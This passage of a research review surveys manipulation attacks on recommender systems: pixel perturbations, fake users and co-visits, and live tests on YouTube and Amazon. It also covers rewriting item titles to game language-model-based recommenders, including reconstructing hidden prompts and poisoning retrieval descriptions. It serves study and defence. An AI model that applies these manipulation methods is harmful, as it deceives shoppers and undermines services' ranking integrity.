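Once the attacker has an estimate, they change every pixel by at most one level on the 0–255 scale, in the direction that should raise the score. They repeat this process up to 20 times, which takes up to 640 uploads per item. Cohen and colleagues stopped at 20 because further changes left visible noise, mostly in white backgrounds.

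### What the attacker sees of the ranking

Many services show the order of items but not their scores. Cohen and colleagues therefore treated position r in a catalogue of N items as a score of 1 − r/N. This approximation is crude, but small changes to the photo move the score within a narrow range, and the attacker only needs to know which direction raises it.

The attack is harder when a service shows only the top of its ranking, since the target usually isn't there. In that case, the attacker opens another account with the same history plus one extra item, chosen to make the target appear in the visible ranking. The attacker measures how changes to the target's photo affect its position for that account, then subtracts an estimate of the extra item's influence.

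VBPR and DeepStyle both use images to recommend items, and DeepStyle also uses item categories. In the main test, the attacker knows one customer's entire purchase history and copies it into a mock account so that the account gets the same recommendations as the customer. An attacker who knows the parameters can calculate the whole gradient exactly. The hit ratio is the share of 100 random customer-item pairs in which the item reached that customer's top 20.

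| What the attacker sees (Cohen and colleagues, HR@20) | Clothing, VBPR | Clothing, DeepStyle | Electronics, VBPR | Electronics, DeepStyle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 91% | 83% | 60% | 66% |
| Scores | 58% | 52% | 27% | 29% |
| Whole ranking | 53% | 54% | 27% | 29% |
| Top 1% of the ranking | 23% | 10% | 50% | 20% |

An attacker who saw scores instead of parameters achieved between 44% and 64% of the hit ratio possible with the parameters. Hiding the scores too made almost no difference, so a service gains little by keeping them private if users can scroll through the full ranking. Showing only the top 1% of the ranking usually reduced the hit ratio more.

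The exception is VBPR on electronics, where the attacker who saw only the top 1% of the ranking did nearly twice as well as the one who saw all of it. The extra account may have produced better estimates there, and an attacker who saw the whole ranking could have used one too.

Cohen and colleagues ranked items against full catalogues of 455,412 clothing items and 224,852 electronics items, which makes their results much more relevant to a large shop than KGAttack's. But the top 1% of the clothing catalogue is about 4,550 items, far more than most shops would recommend to one person. They did not test an attacker who sees only 10 or 20 items.

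Few sellers would know a customer's full purchase history, so Cohen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows nobody's history and creates 200 mock accounts, each with one random item in its history. Changes that raised the target item's score for one account often lowered it for others, so the attacker concentrated on accounts already fairly likely to see the target item. When the attacker could see only the top 1% of the ranking, this put the target item in the top 20 for about 1.6% of users. That would be about 2,000 of the 127,055 people in the clothing data, although the estimate comes from a sample of 1,000.

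The attack could work even where images barely improved the recommendations. Adding images raised a standard measure of ranking accuracy by 23% for clothing but only 2% for electronics. The attacker who saw whole rankings still succeeded in more than a quarter of the electronics tests. A simpler attack, which replaced the target's photo with that of the most popular item in its category, moved the target up by thousands of places on average but almost never into the top 20.

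### Rewriting a title with and without feedback

Words are harder to adjust gradually than pixels, because replacing one word can change a title's meaning. *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests several ways of editing titles to attack recommenders built from language models. The attacker adds no fake users and has no interaction data.

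Without access to the recommender, an attacker can add positive words to the end of an item's title or ask ChatGPT to make the title more attractive. An attacker who can measure the item's exposure can also try small changes, such as a misspelling or a synonym, and keep the ones that increase it. The table gives results for Recformer, which represents each item by its text, after training on each dataset's own interactions.

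| Users with the item in their top 50 (Zhang and colleagues) | Sports | Beauty | Toys | Queries per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original title | 0.26% | 0.43% | 0.43% | none |
| Positive words added | 0.22% | 0.39% | 0.41% | none |
| ChatGPT's rewrite | 0.26% | 0.36% | 0.39% | none |
| Spelling changes chosen with feedback | 0.84% | 1.35% | 1.27% | 34–49 |
| Synonyms chosen with feedback | 1.07% | 1.89% | 1.73% | 87–116 |

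Changing only the text could quadruple an item's exposure, but only when the attacker had feedback. On the beauty data, the synonyms raised the average item's audience from about 97 people to 422. Titles written to attract people left exposure unchanged or reduced it. They did somewhat better on a version of Recformer that hadn't been trained on the dataset, where ChatGPT's rewrites increased exposure by 4% to 27%.

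The attack requires far more access than the query counts suggest. Each query measured the item's exposure across a random 10% of all users, or about 2,236 people in the beauty data. At 116 queries per item, the attacker would need to see about 260,000 recommendation lists to edit one title. An attacker with only 50 accounts couldn't reliably tell which synonym had helped.

The edited titles can also look strange. In one example, "Little People Surprise Sounds Fun Park" became "Little Inhabitants Surprise Sounds Fun Park", and its exposure rose from 1.1% to 7.0%. Little People is the toy's brand, so a seller who made this change might lose shoppers who search for it by name. Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to correct errors in the edited titles. On the untrained Recformer and the beauty data, this cut the exposure of misspelled titles from 2.1% to 0.6%, close to the original 0.5%,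 but the exposure of titles with words replaced by synonyms fell only from 2.8% to 2.0%.

An attacker could avoid querying the target recommender by optimising the wording on a different model, but this worked only when both models were built on the same language model. TALLRec and CoLLM both use LLaMA, and beauty product titles optimised on TALLRec raised CoLLM's average estimated probability that a user would want the item from 21.6% to 27.3%. Titles optimised on Recformer, which uses a different language model, lowered CoLLM's estimate to 20.6%.

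Fake users were much less effective than edited titles against Recformer. On the toy data, adding 1,000 fake users, about 5% of the user base, raised exposure only from 0.42% to 0.48%. A recommender that depends mainly on text seems to resist fake clicks but gives the seller more influence.

### Imitating popular items

A seller who controls an item's page can rewrite all of its text instead of changing a few words. *ID-Free Not Risk-Free* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack of this kind, TextSimu, on recommenders that rely entirely on text and learn no separate vector for each item. TextSimu rewrites an unpopular item's text to resemble that of popular ones. The attacker knows which items are popular, can read their pages, and gets a limited amount of feedback from the recommender, but doesn't know the model or any user's history.

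TextSimu finds the popular item whose text is most similar to the target's and extracts 20 keywords from the 50 most similar popular items. Five copies of a language model, each with a different personality, use this material to rewrite the target's text. The attacker merges their versions, publishes the result and checks whether the service recommends the item more often. The copies then discuss the feedback and suggest further changes.

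The table shows the hit ratios without any fake users. The targets had almost no chance of appearing in recommendations before the attack.

| HR@50 with TextSimu (Wang and colleagues) | Beauty, 9,247 items | Instruments, 77,031 items | Office, 202,514 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoRec | 2.81% | 1.61% | 0.88% |
| ZESRec | 3.15% | 2.83% | 0.91% |
| UnisRec | 5.11% | 5.12% | 1.01% |
| Recformer | 7.42% | 5.44% | 1.25% |

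Replacing the target's text with another random item's text gave at most 0.9%, so the imitation's effect didn't come just from changing the text. Changing the text was again enough on its own, but adding fake users to TextSimu raised its hit ratio by another 11% to 55% in tests on the two smaller datasets.

Wang and colleagues' results on synonyms appear to conflict with Zhang and colleagues'. In Wang and colleagues' tests, TextFooler, the same synonym method, had almost no effect, with a hit ratio of 0.12% against Recformer on the beauty data. They concluded that such edits are too small to influence these recommenders. But when they tested Zhang and colleagues' approach, which keeps the edits that increase exposure, the hit ratio was 2.9%. Feedback on exposure therefore seems to matter at least as much as the size of the edit.

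The paper lists 640,066 users but only 567,040 interactions in the office dataset, fewer than one per user. With so little history, a recommender probably shows many users similar lists, so a single well-placed item could reach thousands of them. The 1.25% for Recformer is about 8,000 users.

### When the instructions are hidden

Some recommenders give a language model each customer's history together with a prompt, a written instruction about what to recommend. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker who knows neither the prompt nor the model. The attacker sees public popularity figures and 20% of the interactions, and can make a limited number of queries. The attack, PUDA, edits the target item's title and adds fake users equal in number to 2% of the genuine ones.

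PUDA first tries to reconstruct the prompt. A language model is given examples of customers' histories and next choices, and generates instructions that could connect them. The attacker tests each instruction on a surrogate, combines and rewords the best ones, and stops when they no longer improve. The attacker also trains the surrogate on the target recommender's answers to slightly altered histories. The attacker then rewrites the title in the style of popular items and of items the surrogate often recommends, and uses the surrogate to build plausible histories for the fake users.

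The table shows the hit ratios for five of the least popular items in each dataset. The older text attacks include the spelling and synonym methods.

| HR@50 (Zhao and colleagues) | Beauty | Goodreads | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.032% | 0% | 0.084% |
| Best older text attack alone | 0.032% | 0.066% | 0.127% |
| Best older text attack with random fake users | 0.045% | 0.056% | 0.147% |
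| PUDA | 0.093% | 0.066% | 0.164% |

PUDA roughly tripled the hit ratio on the beauty data and doubled it on Steam, but the ratios remained tiny. If they are shares of genuine users, about 805 fake accounts raised the beauty items' audience from 13 people to 37. On Goodreads, 121 fake accounts added about four people to the audience, and inserting punctuation in the title worked equally well without fake accounts. Ranking items at random would give each one a hit ratio of 0.092% on the beauty data, 0.156% on Steam and 1.2% on Goodreads. At best, the attack made the least popular items about as visible as an average one.

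Zhao and colleagues argue that text alone is often not enough for obscure items. The figures for older attacks support this on the beauty data but not on Goodreads, and the paper doesn't list PUDA's hit ratio without fake users. The surrogate and the target also both use versions of LLaMA, which makes the test easier than it seems. Zhang and colleagues' edited titles transferred only between models that both used LLaMA.

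The rewritten titles look more natural than those of the older attacks. PUDA changed "Sorme Water Proof Eyebrow Pencil Soft Gray" to "Sorme Eyebrow Pencil - Waterproof, Long-Wearing Soft Gray, 0.04 oz". If the pencil really is long-wearing and that size, a shop would have little reason to object. An honest seller might make the same edit to help customers, so it is difficult to distinguish an attack from ordinary marketing.

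### Small edits to film descriptions

A recommender can also search a database of item descriptions for a shortlist, then have a language model choose from that shortlist. *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2025) tests edits to such descriptions on a small MovieLens dataset. The attacker knows which films are popular but makes no queries and adds no fake users. The attacker uses a language model to change about 10% of a description by adding emotional words, borrowing phrases from similar films, or both.

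The results depended on which model compared the descriptions. With OpenAI's model, using both kinds of edit moved the promoted films up from an average position of 31.5 to 25.2 in the shortlist, and from 7.0 to 4.7 in one version of the final list. With an open model called Sentence Transformer, the same edits moved the films down, from 21.0 to 32.2 and from 5.3 to 7.5. Across all promotion tests, the films' average position improved in eight of nine comparisons with OpenAI's model and in one of nine with Sentence Transformer.

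Nazary and colleagues also report success at demoting popular films, but their own figures contradict this. The films' average position moved down in only two of 18 comparisons and up in the rest. Average position is also a poor measure, because it appears to include only the lists that contained the film. In one promotion test the average is exactly 1.00, which suggests that the films appeared in very few lists. The paper doesn't report how many people would have seen the films, so it is only weak evidence that edits made without feedback can work.

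### From short lists to large catalogues

These studies ranked the target against as few as 100 other items and as many as 450,000 or more. The target's rank after an attack depends on how far the attack raises its score relative to the other items' scores. If scores follow a bell curve, an item needs to be 0.85 standard deviations above average to enter the top 20 of 101 items, 2.9 to enter the top 20 of 12,101, and 3.9 to enter the top 20 of 455,412. An attack that adds one standard deviation to an average item's score would therefore put it in the top 20 in KGAttack's 101-item test, but not in either of the larger catalogues.

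The requirement rises quickly at first and then more slowly as the catalogue grows, so a full catalogue of about 12,000 items, like the one in Zhang and colleagues' beauty data, is a reasonable guide to a large shop. Wang and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their office catalogue is 22 times as large as their beauty catalogue, but the hit ratio against Recformer fell only by a factor of six. This comparison is rough because the two datasets also differ in sparsity.

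The size of the language model may also matter. The target in Zhao and colleagues' study has three billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. A larger model might detect that "Little Inhabitants" is an odd name for a toy and ignore it, but it might also respond more strongly to persuasive writing. None of these studies compared small and large versions of the same recommender, so they don't show which effect would be stronger.

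Many language models are also too slow to score every item for every user. Three of the four recommenders in Zhang and colleagues' study couldn't rank the full catalogue, so the researchers measured each model's estimated probability that a user would want an item. Replacing words with synonyms raised TALLRec's average estimate on the beauty data from 5.7% to 17.2%. On a large service, another model would first have to shortlist the item. If that model used only clicks, an unpopular item might never reach the language model, even with a new title. If it compared descriptions, as in Nazary and colleagues' system, one text edit could help or harm the item at both stages.

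## Retraining and model updates

Fake clicks have no effect until the service trains on them, and the service keeps training afterwards. Later updates add genuine clicks that the attacker couldn't plan for, and may drop the fake ones. How long an attack lasts therefore depends on how the service updates its model, which outsiders seldom know in detail.

### Four kinds of update

Full retraining fits the model to all past and new interactions, and takes longer as the records grow. A service can instead retrain only on a recent window, such as the last 90 days. An incremental update adjusts the current parameters using only new interactions. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2020) call this fine-tuning in *How to Retrain Recommender System?*, and also describe a compromise that adds a sample of old interactions to the new ones.

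A service can also refresh its item index, the stored item vectors it searches, without changing the model. Nazary and colleagues give the example of an item that has just won an award. A recommender that uses item descriptions can reflect the award by recomputing that item's vector.

The most accurate way to update a recommender depends partly on how quickly tastes change. Zhang, Feng and colleagues split news clicks and Yelp visits into periods, updated a matrix factorisation model after each one, and tested it on the next. They ranked each item a person chose against 999 others. For news, fine-tuning put the chosen article in the top ten 22% of the time, compared with 9% for full retraining. For Yelp, full retraining did better, with 29% against 24%, but even a shortened and slightly less accurate version of it took 24 to 29 minutes per update, compared with about 35 seconds for fine-tuning.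 A news site therefore has a good reason to let old data, including fake clicks, lose influence, while a restaurant guide has a reason to keep using it.

### The wait before an attack works

*Curie* (Laishram and Phoha, 2016) studies poisoned classifiers rather than recommenders, but its description of periodic retraining applies to both. New data collects in a buffer, and the model is retrained after a fixed time or when its performance drops too far. The proposed defence removes suspicious records from the buffer before retraining. A recommender service that retrains weekly has up to a week to find fake users, while one that updates every minute has to detect them almost immediately or repair the damage later.

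The wait between updates also matters to an attacker who learns by trial and error, as in PoisonRec. If each attempt needs one update, 100 attempts take almost two years with weekly retraining, but less than two hours with updates every minute. An attacker can avoid the wait by practising on a simulator, as Zhang and colleagues did with LOKI.

An edited item description can take effect as soon as the service refreshes its index. Later clicks don't dilute the edit, because they don't change the text. However, an edit fitted to one version of the network that turns text into vectors may stop working when the service retrains that network. Nazary and colleagues allowed their system either to re-index or to retrain on the edited descriptions, so their results don't separate these two cases.

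### How long fake clicks count

Suppose a shop recommends items that people visit together. In the first week, item A has 400 genuine co-visits with other items, and an attacker adds 100 fake co-visits between A and the target item T. The fake ones make up 20% of A's 500 co-visits. The attacker then stops, and A gets another 400 genuine co-visits each week, none of them with T.

The fake share falls to 100/900, or 11%, in the second week with either full retraining or a two-week window. With full retraining, it then keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, while with a two-week window it drops to zero in the third week.

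Incremental updates depend on how strongly the model reacts to new data. In a simplified version, each update gives the new week's data a weight of w and the model's existing estimate a weight of 1 − w. If the first week's model learned from all 500 co-visits, the fake share in week n is

20% × (1 − w)ⁿ⁻¹

| Fake share of the evidence | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
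| Full history | 20% | 11% | 7.7% | 5.9% | 2.4% |
| Two-week window | 20% | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Incremental, w = 0.5 | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 0.04% |
| Incremental, w = 0.1 | 20% | 18% | 16% | 15% | 7.7% |

A model that updates incrementally can therefore lose the effect of an attack much faster or much more slowly than one that retrains on everything. With w = 0.1, the fake share stays higher than it would under full-history retraining until week 32. Adding 100 fake co-visits every week keeps the share at 20% in all four cases, so an attacker can maintain the effect through updates but has to keep adding fake co-visits to do so.

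In real models, an incremental update usually changes only the vectors of users and items that appear in the new data. If nobody interacts with T, its vector may stay where the fake clicks left it, unless the service also trains on occasions when it showed T and nobody clicked. The attack's effect may therefore last longest for obscure items, which attackers often want to promote.

The effect of deleting fake accounts also depends on how the service updates its model. Retraining from scratch without the accounts removes their influence, but if the service updates incrementally, the parameters will still reflect what the model learned from them.

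### From evidence to rankings

Recommendations can change abruptly even when the fake share shrinks gradually. Suppose 90 of A's 400 weekly co-visits are with item B, and everyone who visited B or T also visited A. Under the toy shop's cosine formula, the one with more visitors is more similar to A. T leads 100 to 90 in the first week, but if the shop keeps its full history, T trails 100 to 180 in the second. A shop that shows only one related item would then stop showing T, while one that shows ten might keep it.

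Genuine customers can prolong the attack. While the shop recommends T, some of A's visitors will click it, which adds genuine co-visits. If more than 80 of them do so by the end of the second week, T stays ahead of B. T could keep its place after every fake co-visit has expired if enough people keep clicking. This is more likely if T is a product that people want but hadn't found.

There is some theory about when genuine data limits manipulation. Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, studied algorithms whose predictions mix what they would learn from honest data with what they would learn from fake data. As a person rates more products, it becomes clearer which of the two fits that person, and the algorithm gives the other less weight. If a share r of the data is fake and the person has rated n products, the average distortion is at most

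(1/n) × ln(1/(1 − r))

Yan and Van Roy apply this to a system that predicts like-or-dislike ratings correctly 80% of the time. If 10% of the ratings are fake, the system can keep its accuracy above 75% by waiting until each person has rated 21 products. By the same calculation, if later genuine data cut the fake share to 5%, about ten ratings per person would be enough.

This guarantee doesn't cover nearest-neighbour methods. As someone rates more products, these methods may drop honest neighbours and keep fake ones, so the distortion may not shrink. For the algorithms it does cover, the guarantee limits only the average distortion over all products, so predictions for one promoted item could remain badly distorted while those for other items recover.

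### How often services update

Published intervals between model updates range from weeks to seconds. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2020) described daily or weekly retraining as common practice. *Situating Recommender Systems in Practice* (Schnabel, Wan and Yang, 2022) reported that services refresh trained models only every couple of days or weeks because of the expense. Several large companies have described systems that update much faster.

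*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, that first trains on historical data in a single pass, then continues to learn from live clicks. *Model Freshness Systems at Scale* (Meta, 2025) describes how Meta shortened the delay before new parameters reach users. *Ekko* (Sima, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reports the shortest delay.

| Source | What the service updates | Interval or delay |
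|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Feng and colleagues, common practice in 2020 | Whole model | A day or a week |
| Schnabel and colleagues, common practice | Whole model | Days or weeks |
| Meta, 2021–22 | Whole model | 3–6 hours |
| Meta, 2022–23 | Selected parts | 10–30 minutes |
| Meta, since 2024 | Individual parts, as soon as they change | About a minute |
| Liu and colleagues | User and item vectors | Minutes |
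| Liu and colleagues | Rest of the network | A day |
| Sima and colleagues | Model updates | 2.4 seconds |

These figures show how soon a fake click could start to affect a model, but not how long the effect would last. A model that updates every minute may still react only slightly to each new click. The fastest figures don't apply to every model, since Meta says some of its models do well with hourly updates.

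Companies have good reasons to update quickly. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, found that more than 10% of the vector parameters in a ByteDance system changed within ten minutes. The accuracy of a model they tested on ByteDance data fell quickly between updates and recovered after each one. In a week-long live test of an advertising model, Liu and colleagues found that continuous training improved a standard accuracy measure by 14% to 18% over batch training. The interval between updates mattered less in their test on public advertising data, where shortening it from five hours to 30 minutes raised the same measure only from 79.66% to 79.80%. A service might therefore be able to allow a few hours for detecting fake users without losing much accuracy, although this will vary between services.

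Faster updates also leave less time for checks. For its riskiest updates, Meta can test a model for tens of minutes, then run it on 10% of its servers for another 15 minutes before updating the rest. For its fastest updates, it relies on basic checks and a quick rollback if something goes wrong. *Ekko* skips the usual validation step to send updates out faster. But checks on overall accuracy would probably miss an attack that promotes a single item, because such an attack barely changes most recommendations.

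Monolith also gives vectors only to users and items that appear often enough, and deletes the vectors of those that have been inactive for a set time. Fake accounts with only a few clicks might never get a vector. A very obscure target item might not get one either, although fake clicks could help it reach the minimum. Deleting an inactive fake user's vector doesn't undo the changes that the user's clicks made to T's vector, which the service keeps as long as T remains active.

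### One round of training

Most attack studies train the target recommender once, on genuine and fake data together, and measure the result immediately. *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation* (2025) follows this pattern, even though its target learns from the order in which people choose items. The model is updated once on all the histories, and the attacker aims to influence that updated version.

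Recommender research in general has a similar gap. Schnabel and colleagues reviewed 223 papers that proposed recommendation algorithms between 2016 and 2021. Only a handful explained how to retrain the model incrementally, so researchers who attack standard published models can find few with an update procedure.

Data with timestamps doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *LoReTTA* (2025) attacks models that predict future links in a network from dated interactions. The attacker alters the network before training and draws the fake links' dates from the same distribution as the real links' dates. A real attacker can't add clicks to last year's records, so the fake clicks would all be recent. That might make them more influential in a model that favours new data, but also easier to notice.

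Mao and colleagues tested IndirectAD with half of each dataset's users and present this as a check on outdated data, but the paper doesn't describe splitting the data by date. Two of the datasets include timestamps, so the researchers could have given the attacker only the older interactions.

Unless the users were split by date, the attacker's half of the data covers the same period as the other half, so it includes the newest products and reflects current tastes. An attacker with old data might choose a trigger item that has since gone out of fashion, or might not find the target item in the data. The test is therefore better evidence that the attack works when half of the users are missing than that it works with old data.

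Mao and colleagues' experiment includes some dilution of the fake users. On Amazon Books, ten fake users are about 0.1% of the half of the users that the attacker sees, but only 0.05% of all 21,965 users. The attack still had some effect after the number of genuine users doubled. But the experiment doesn't include a target trained on the attacker's half alone for comparison, so we don't know how much the dilution weakened the attack.

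### Attacks on systems that keep learning

Most research on attacking systems that learn continuously concerns bandits, algorithms that choose an item to show, observe the response and adjust before choosing again. Ma and Zhou (2023) prove in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* that an attacker who can alter the responses can make a broad class of these algorithms choose a target item in nearly every round. The average interference per round falls towards zero as the number of rounds grows. The attacker can do this without knowing which algorithm is in use, as long as they know how fast its losses grow relative to those of the best fixed choice.

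*Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020) reaches a similar result for recommenders that use information about each user, with the total tampering required growing only logarithmically with the number of rounds. If it were exactly proportional to the logarithm, it would only double between 1,000 rounds and a million. *Learning to Attack* (2026) tests attacks that alter the information the algorithm receives about each situation. Its method made neural-network bandits choose the target 47% to 55% of the time, compared with 21% to 33% for the best earlier attack.

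These results show that continuous learning doesn't by itself protect a recommender, but they assume the attacker can change the responses recorded for genuine customers, which is much harder than opening an account and clicking. The attacker also keeps interfering as the system learns, so the results don't show how long the effect would last if the attacker stopped.

Updates might strengthen some attacks. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* describes an attacker who first feeds a model data that leaves its accuracy unchanged but makes it more fragile. A single update on a final poisoned batch then causes a large drop in accuracy. The experiments used image classifiers, and the attacker adapted each batch to the model's current state, which an outsider attacking a recommender would rarely know. The attack also aims to reduce the model's accuracy, which is a different goal from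 promoting one product.

Researchers have hardly measured how long fake users keep an item in people's recommendations over several model updates. Dated records would allow a fairly simple test. An experimenter could add fake users in one period of the Yelp data, update the model as Zhang, Feng and colleagues did, and report the hit ratio after each later period. Repeating the test with full retraining, retraining on a recent window of data, and incremental updates would show how much the update method matters. The test would still miss any genuine clicks that the attack attracted, because the people in the records never saw the altered recommendations.

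## Tests on live services and the limits of offline tests

Offline experiments leave out a real service's fraud checks, its update schedule and most of its catalogue. Tests on live services include all three, but researchers have run only a few, mainly between 2013 and 2019, and the services have changed since.

The live experiments also tested simpler attacks than most offline studies do. Some tested profile pollution, which changes a single account's history. Others made repeated visits to two items in succession so that the service would start recommending one on the other's page. None of the live experiments registered fake users, gave each one a long history and waited for a personalised model to train on them.

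### Changing one person's history

In *Take This Personally*, Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013) changed individual users' histories on YouTube, Google search and Amazon. Their attacker runs a web page that makes each visitor's browser silently send requests to one of these services. The service treats the requests as the visitor's own views or searches and personalises later pages accordingly. The attacker needs a rough idea of how the service uses a person's history, but no interaction data.

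At the time, YouTube showed 20 to 40 suggestions next to each video, two of them personalised. To promote a video, the attacker added related videos to the person's watch history. The table shows how often this attack and similar ones on the other two services worked.

| Attack (Xing and colleagues) | What they tried to promote | Success |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, new accounts | Videos from 100 popular channels | All 100 channels |
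| YouTube, 22 volunteers' accounts | One moderately popular channel | 64% of volunteers |
| Google, based on recent searches | 846 pages already among the first ten results | 44% moved up |
| Google, based on recent searches | 1,290 pages ranked 11th to 30th | 28% reached the top ten |
| Google, based on long-term history | 4,959 pages already among the first ten results | 17% moved up |
| Google, based on long-term history | 11,020 pages ranked 11th to 30th | Under 1% reached the top ten |
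| Amazon, new accounts | 3,200 bestsellers | About 78% |

New YouTube accounts were the easiest to attack because they had no other history to compete with the attack. The volunteers had long histories, and an attack counted as a success only if a promoted video appeared next to all three videos the volunteer chose to watch. The long-term Google figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried up to 25 sets of search terms for each page and kept the best. The attacks based on recent searches worked more often but lasted only ten minutes or four further searches, whichever came first.

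On Amazon, the attack became less effective as products became less popular. Xing and colleagues attribute this to obscure products having few links to other products. Gift cards were an exception among the bestsellers: the attack succeeded only 5% of the time. Amazon tended to recommend its own cards whatever the attacker searched for.

One of the YouTube tests came closer to data poisoning. The researchers uploaded two videos and asked volunteers to watch one after the other. After fewer than 70 views of each, YouTube's recommender had linked the two. When the researchers then added one of them to a new account's history, YouTube recommended the other next to all 114 test videos. It never recommended it to accounts without the added video.

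Fewer than 70 views had an effect on one of the world's largest websites because the videos were new and had no other viewers. But the attack reached only accounts whose history the attacker had changed, so to reach 10,000 people, an attacker would have to get each of them to visit the malicious page.

The researchers used new accounts or volunteers' accounts, promoted only one channel to the YouTube volunteers to limit the inconvenience, and did not alter Amazon purchase histories. They said each service could block the attack with fairly simple steps, such as requiring a token that proves a request came from the service's own pages. The success rates therefore reflect how these sites worked in 2013.

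### Linking two items for everyone

In *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, Yang, Gong and Cai (2017) tried to change recommendations that every visitor sees. They tested their attack on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn.

The attack targets recommenders that count co-visits, which are visits to two items by the same person in quick succession. The recommender stores the number of visits to each item, w, and the number of co-visits for each pair, c. In the version that Yang and colleagues give for YouTube, the similarity of items A and T is

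c(A, T) / (w(A) × w(T))

The page for A lists the items most similar to A, as long as they are popular enough to pass a threshold. The attacker picks some existing items, called anchors, and adds fake co-visits between each anchor and the target. Dividing by w(A) affects every item on A's list equally, so after f fake co-visits, T overtakes item B on that list when

(c(A, T) + f) / (w(T) + f) > c(A, B) / w(B)

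Suppose T has 1,000 visits, none shared with A, and B has 3,827 visits, 400 of them shared with A. The attacker then needs 117 fake co-visits. The attacker uses an optimisation program to divide a limited number of fake co-visits among the anchors to maximise the chance that a random visitor sees T.

Yang and colleagues define three levels of knowledge:

| Level | What the attacker knows | Who might have it |
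|---|---|---|
| High | All visits and co-visits, and the popularity threshold | An insider |
| Medium | Recommendation lists and each item's popularity | An outsider on YouTube, which shows view counts |
| Low | Recommendation lists only | An outsider on Amazon or eBay |

Outsiders use the same attack as the insider but have to estimate the numbers they can't see. To do this, they can add an item of their own and create co-visits with an existing item until the new one appears on the existing item's recommendation list. They know how many visits their own item has, which limits what the unknown numbers for the items around it could be. Attackers who know less therefore need more preparation and make less accurate estimates.

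The researchers compared the three levels on artificial data, where they could give a simulated attacker an insider's information. On the live services, they had only an outsider's information. For about 21 days, they repeatedly chose anchors, added fake co-visits and checked the results, with each round taking 48 to 72 hours. They report that their attack was effective on real services. The schedule allowed only seven to ten rounds, which would give an attack like PoisonRec very little feedback.

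### The same attack on four services

*Understanding the Manipulation on Recommender Systems through Web Injection* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) gives clearer success rates for fake co-visits. The attacker controls a public Wi-Fi router or a similar device and alters unencrypted web pages as they pass through, so that people's browsers visit chosen items in the background. These visits come from real customers' accounts, so a service can't stop the attack just by ignoring visitors who aren't logged in.

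For the co-visit tests, the researchers generated the visits with their own software, usually for a week, without altering anyone's web pages. They then checked whether the target had appeared on the anchor's list. They used 100 pairs of items for each YouTube test and 50 pairs for each test on the other services. Taobao is a Chinese shopping site, and 360 App Market is a Chinese app store.

| Pairs in which the target appeared (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues) | Visits without logging in | Visits from logged-in accounts |
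|---|---|---|
| 360 App Market | 82% | 88% |
| Taobao | 30% | 44% |
| YouTube | 7% | 68% |
| Yelp | 0% | 4% |

The two columns measure different things. Visits made without logging in had to change the list shown to the public, while visits from a logged-in account only had to change what that account saw. On YouTube, it was much easier to influence one account's recommendations than everyone's.

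The attack without accounts worked on most pairs in one app store but on none on Yelp, so no single success rate applies to all live platforms. On YouTube, less popular videos seemed easier to attack. The 100 anchor videos averaged 2.43 million views, but the seven on which the attack succeeded averaged 75,700. A popular video probably has more genuine co-visits for the fake ones to outweigh.

The researchers checked that each target was missing from the anchor's list just before the attack, but they don't describe a comparison group of similar pairs that they left alone. They had chosen anchors that resembled the targets, so some targets might have appeared without any attack. Such appearances could explain part of the 7% for YouTube but hardly affect the 82% for the app store. In another test, nine accounts liked and commented on both videos in 100 pairs, and 15 of the targets appeared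 on the public lists. Some of these might also have appeared without the attack.

Yelp's resistance seems to conflict with the 2017 study, which lists Yelp among the services attacked. Yelp may have changed its system in the meantime, or the earlier attack may have been better at choosing anchors.

### Newer evidence from YouTube

YouTube has changed its recommendation algorithm since these experiments. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, 2024) studied how it behaved after changes made in 2019. When a bot with a history of partisan viewing switched to moderate videos, within about 30 videos the suggestions beside each video stopped reflecting the old preference. The homepage adjusted more slowly. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) found that watching a topic made it more common on the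 homepage, though the topic never filled more than half of the recommendations.

The two studies suggest that changing someone's history would still affect their recommendations and that the effect would fade as they watched other things, though neither study tested an attack. In 2013, Xing and colleagues found that YouTube was still using videos watched two weeks earlier in its recommendations.

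Evidence also comes from people who manipulate YouTube for money. Kuchhal and Li (2022), in *A View into YouTube View Fraud*, followed a campaign on 123Movies, a pirate streaming site, for nine months from July 2020. Before each film, the site made its visitors watch at least 30 seconds of a YouTube video whose creator had paid for views. These views came from real people, so they are presumably harder to detect than views from bots. The researchers found more than 270,000 videos in the campaign.

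They could follow about 22,000 of these videos from the start of their promotion. Most gained views in the first few days, but within a week the median video had fewer views than when the researchers first recorded it. Over the whole period, the median change was 0, +232 or −136 views, depending on which of three services had supplied the video to 123Movies. Kuchhal and Li think YouTube detected and removed many of the fake views. More than 70% of the channels promoted only one video, perhaps because their owners were disappointed with the results.

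Removing views from a public counter doesn't necessarily undo their effect on recommendations. *Doing data science with platforms crumbs* (2022) points out that if YouTube's recommendations respond to fake views before YouTube removes them, a video could attract real viewers in the meantime. A small share of the videos on 123Movies grew substantially, but Kuchhal and Li couldn't tell whether those videos had attracted real viewers or YouTube had missed the fraud.

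### How many accounts is 1%?

Offline studies give attack size as a percentage of users, which can make attacks of very different sizes look alike. One percent of MovieLens-1M's 6,040 users is 60 accounts. At Kuaishou, whose recommender serves 400 million people a day, 1% would be four million.

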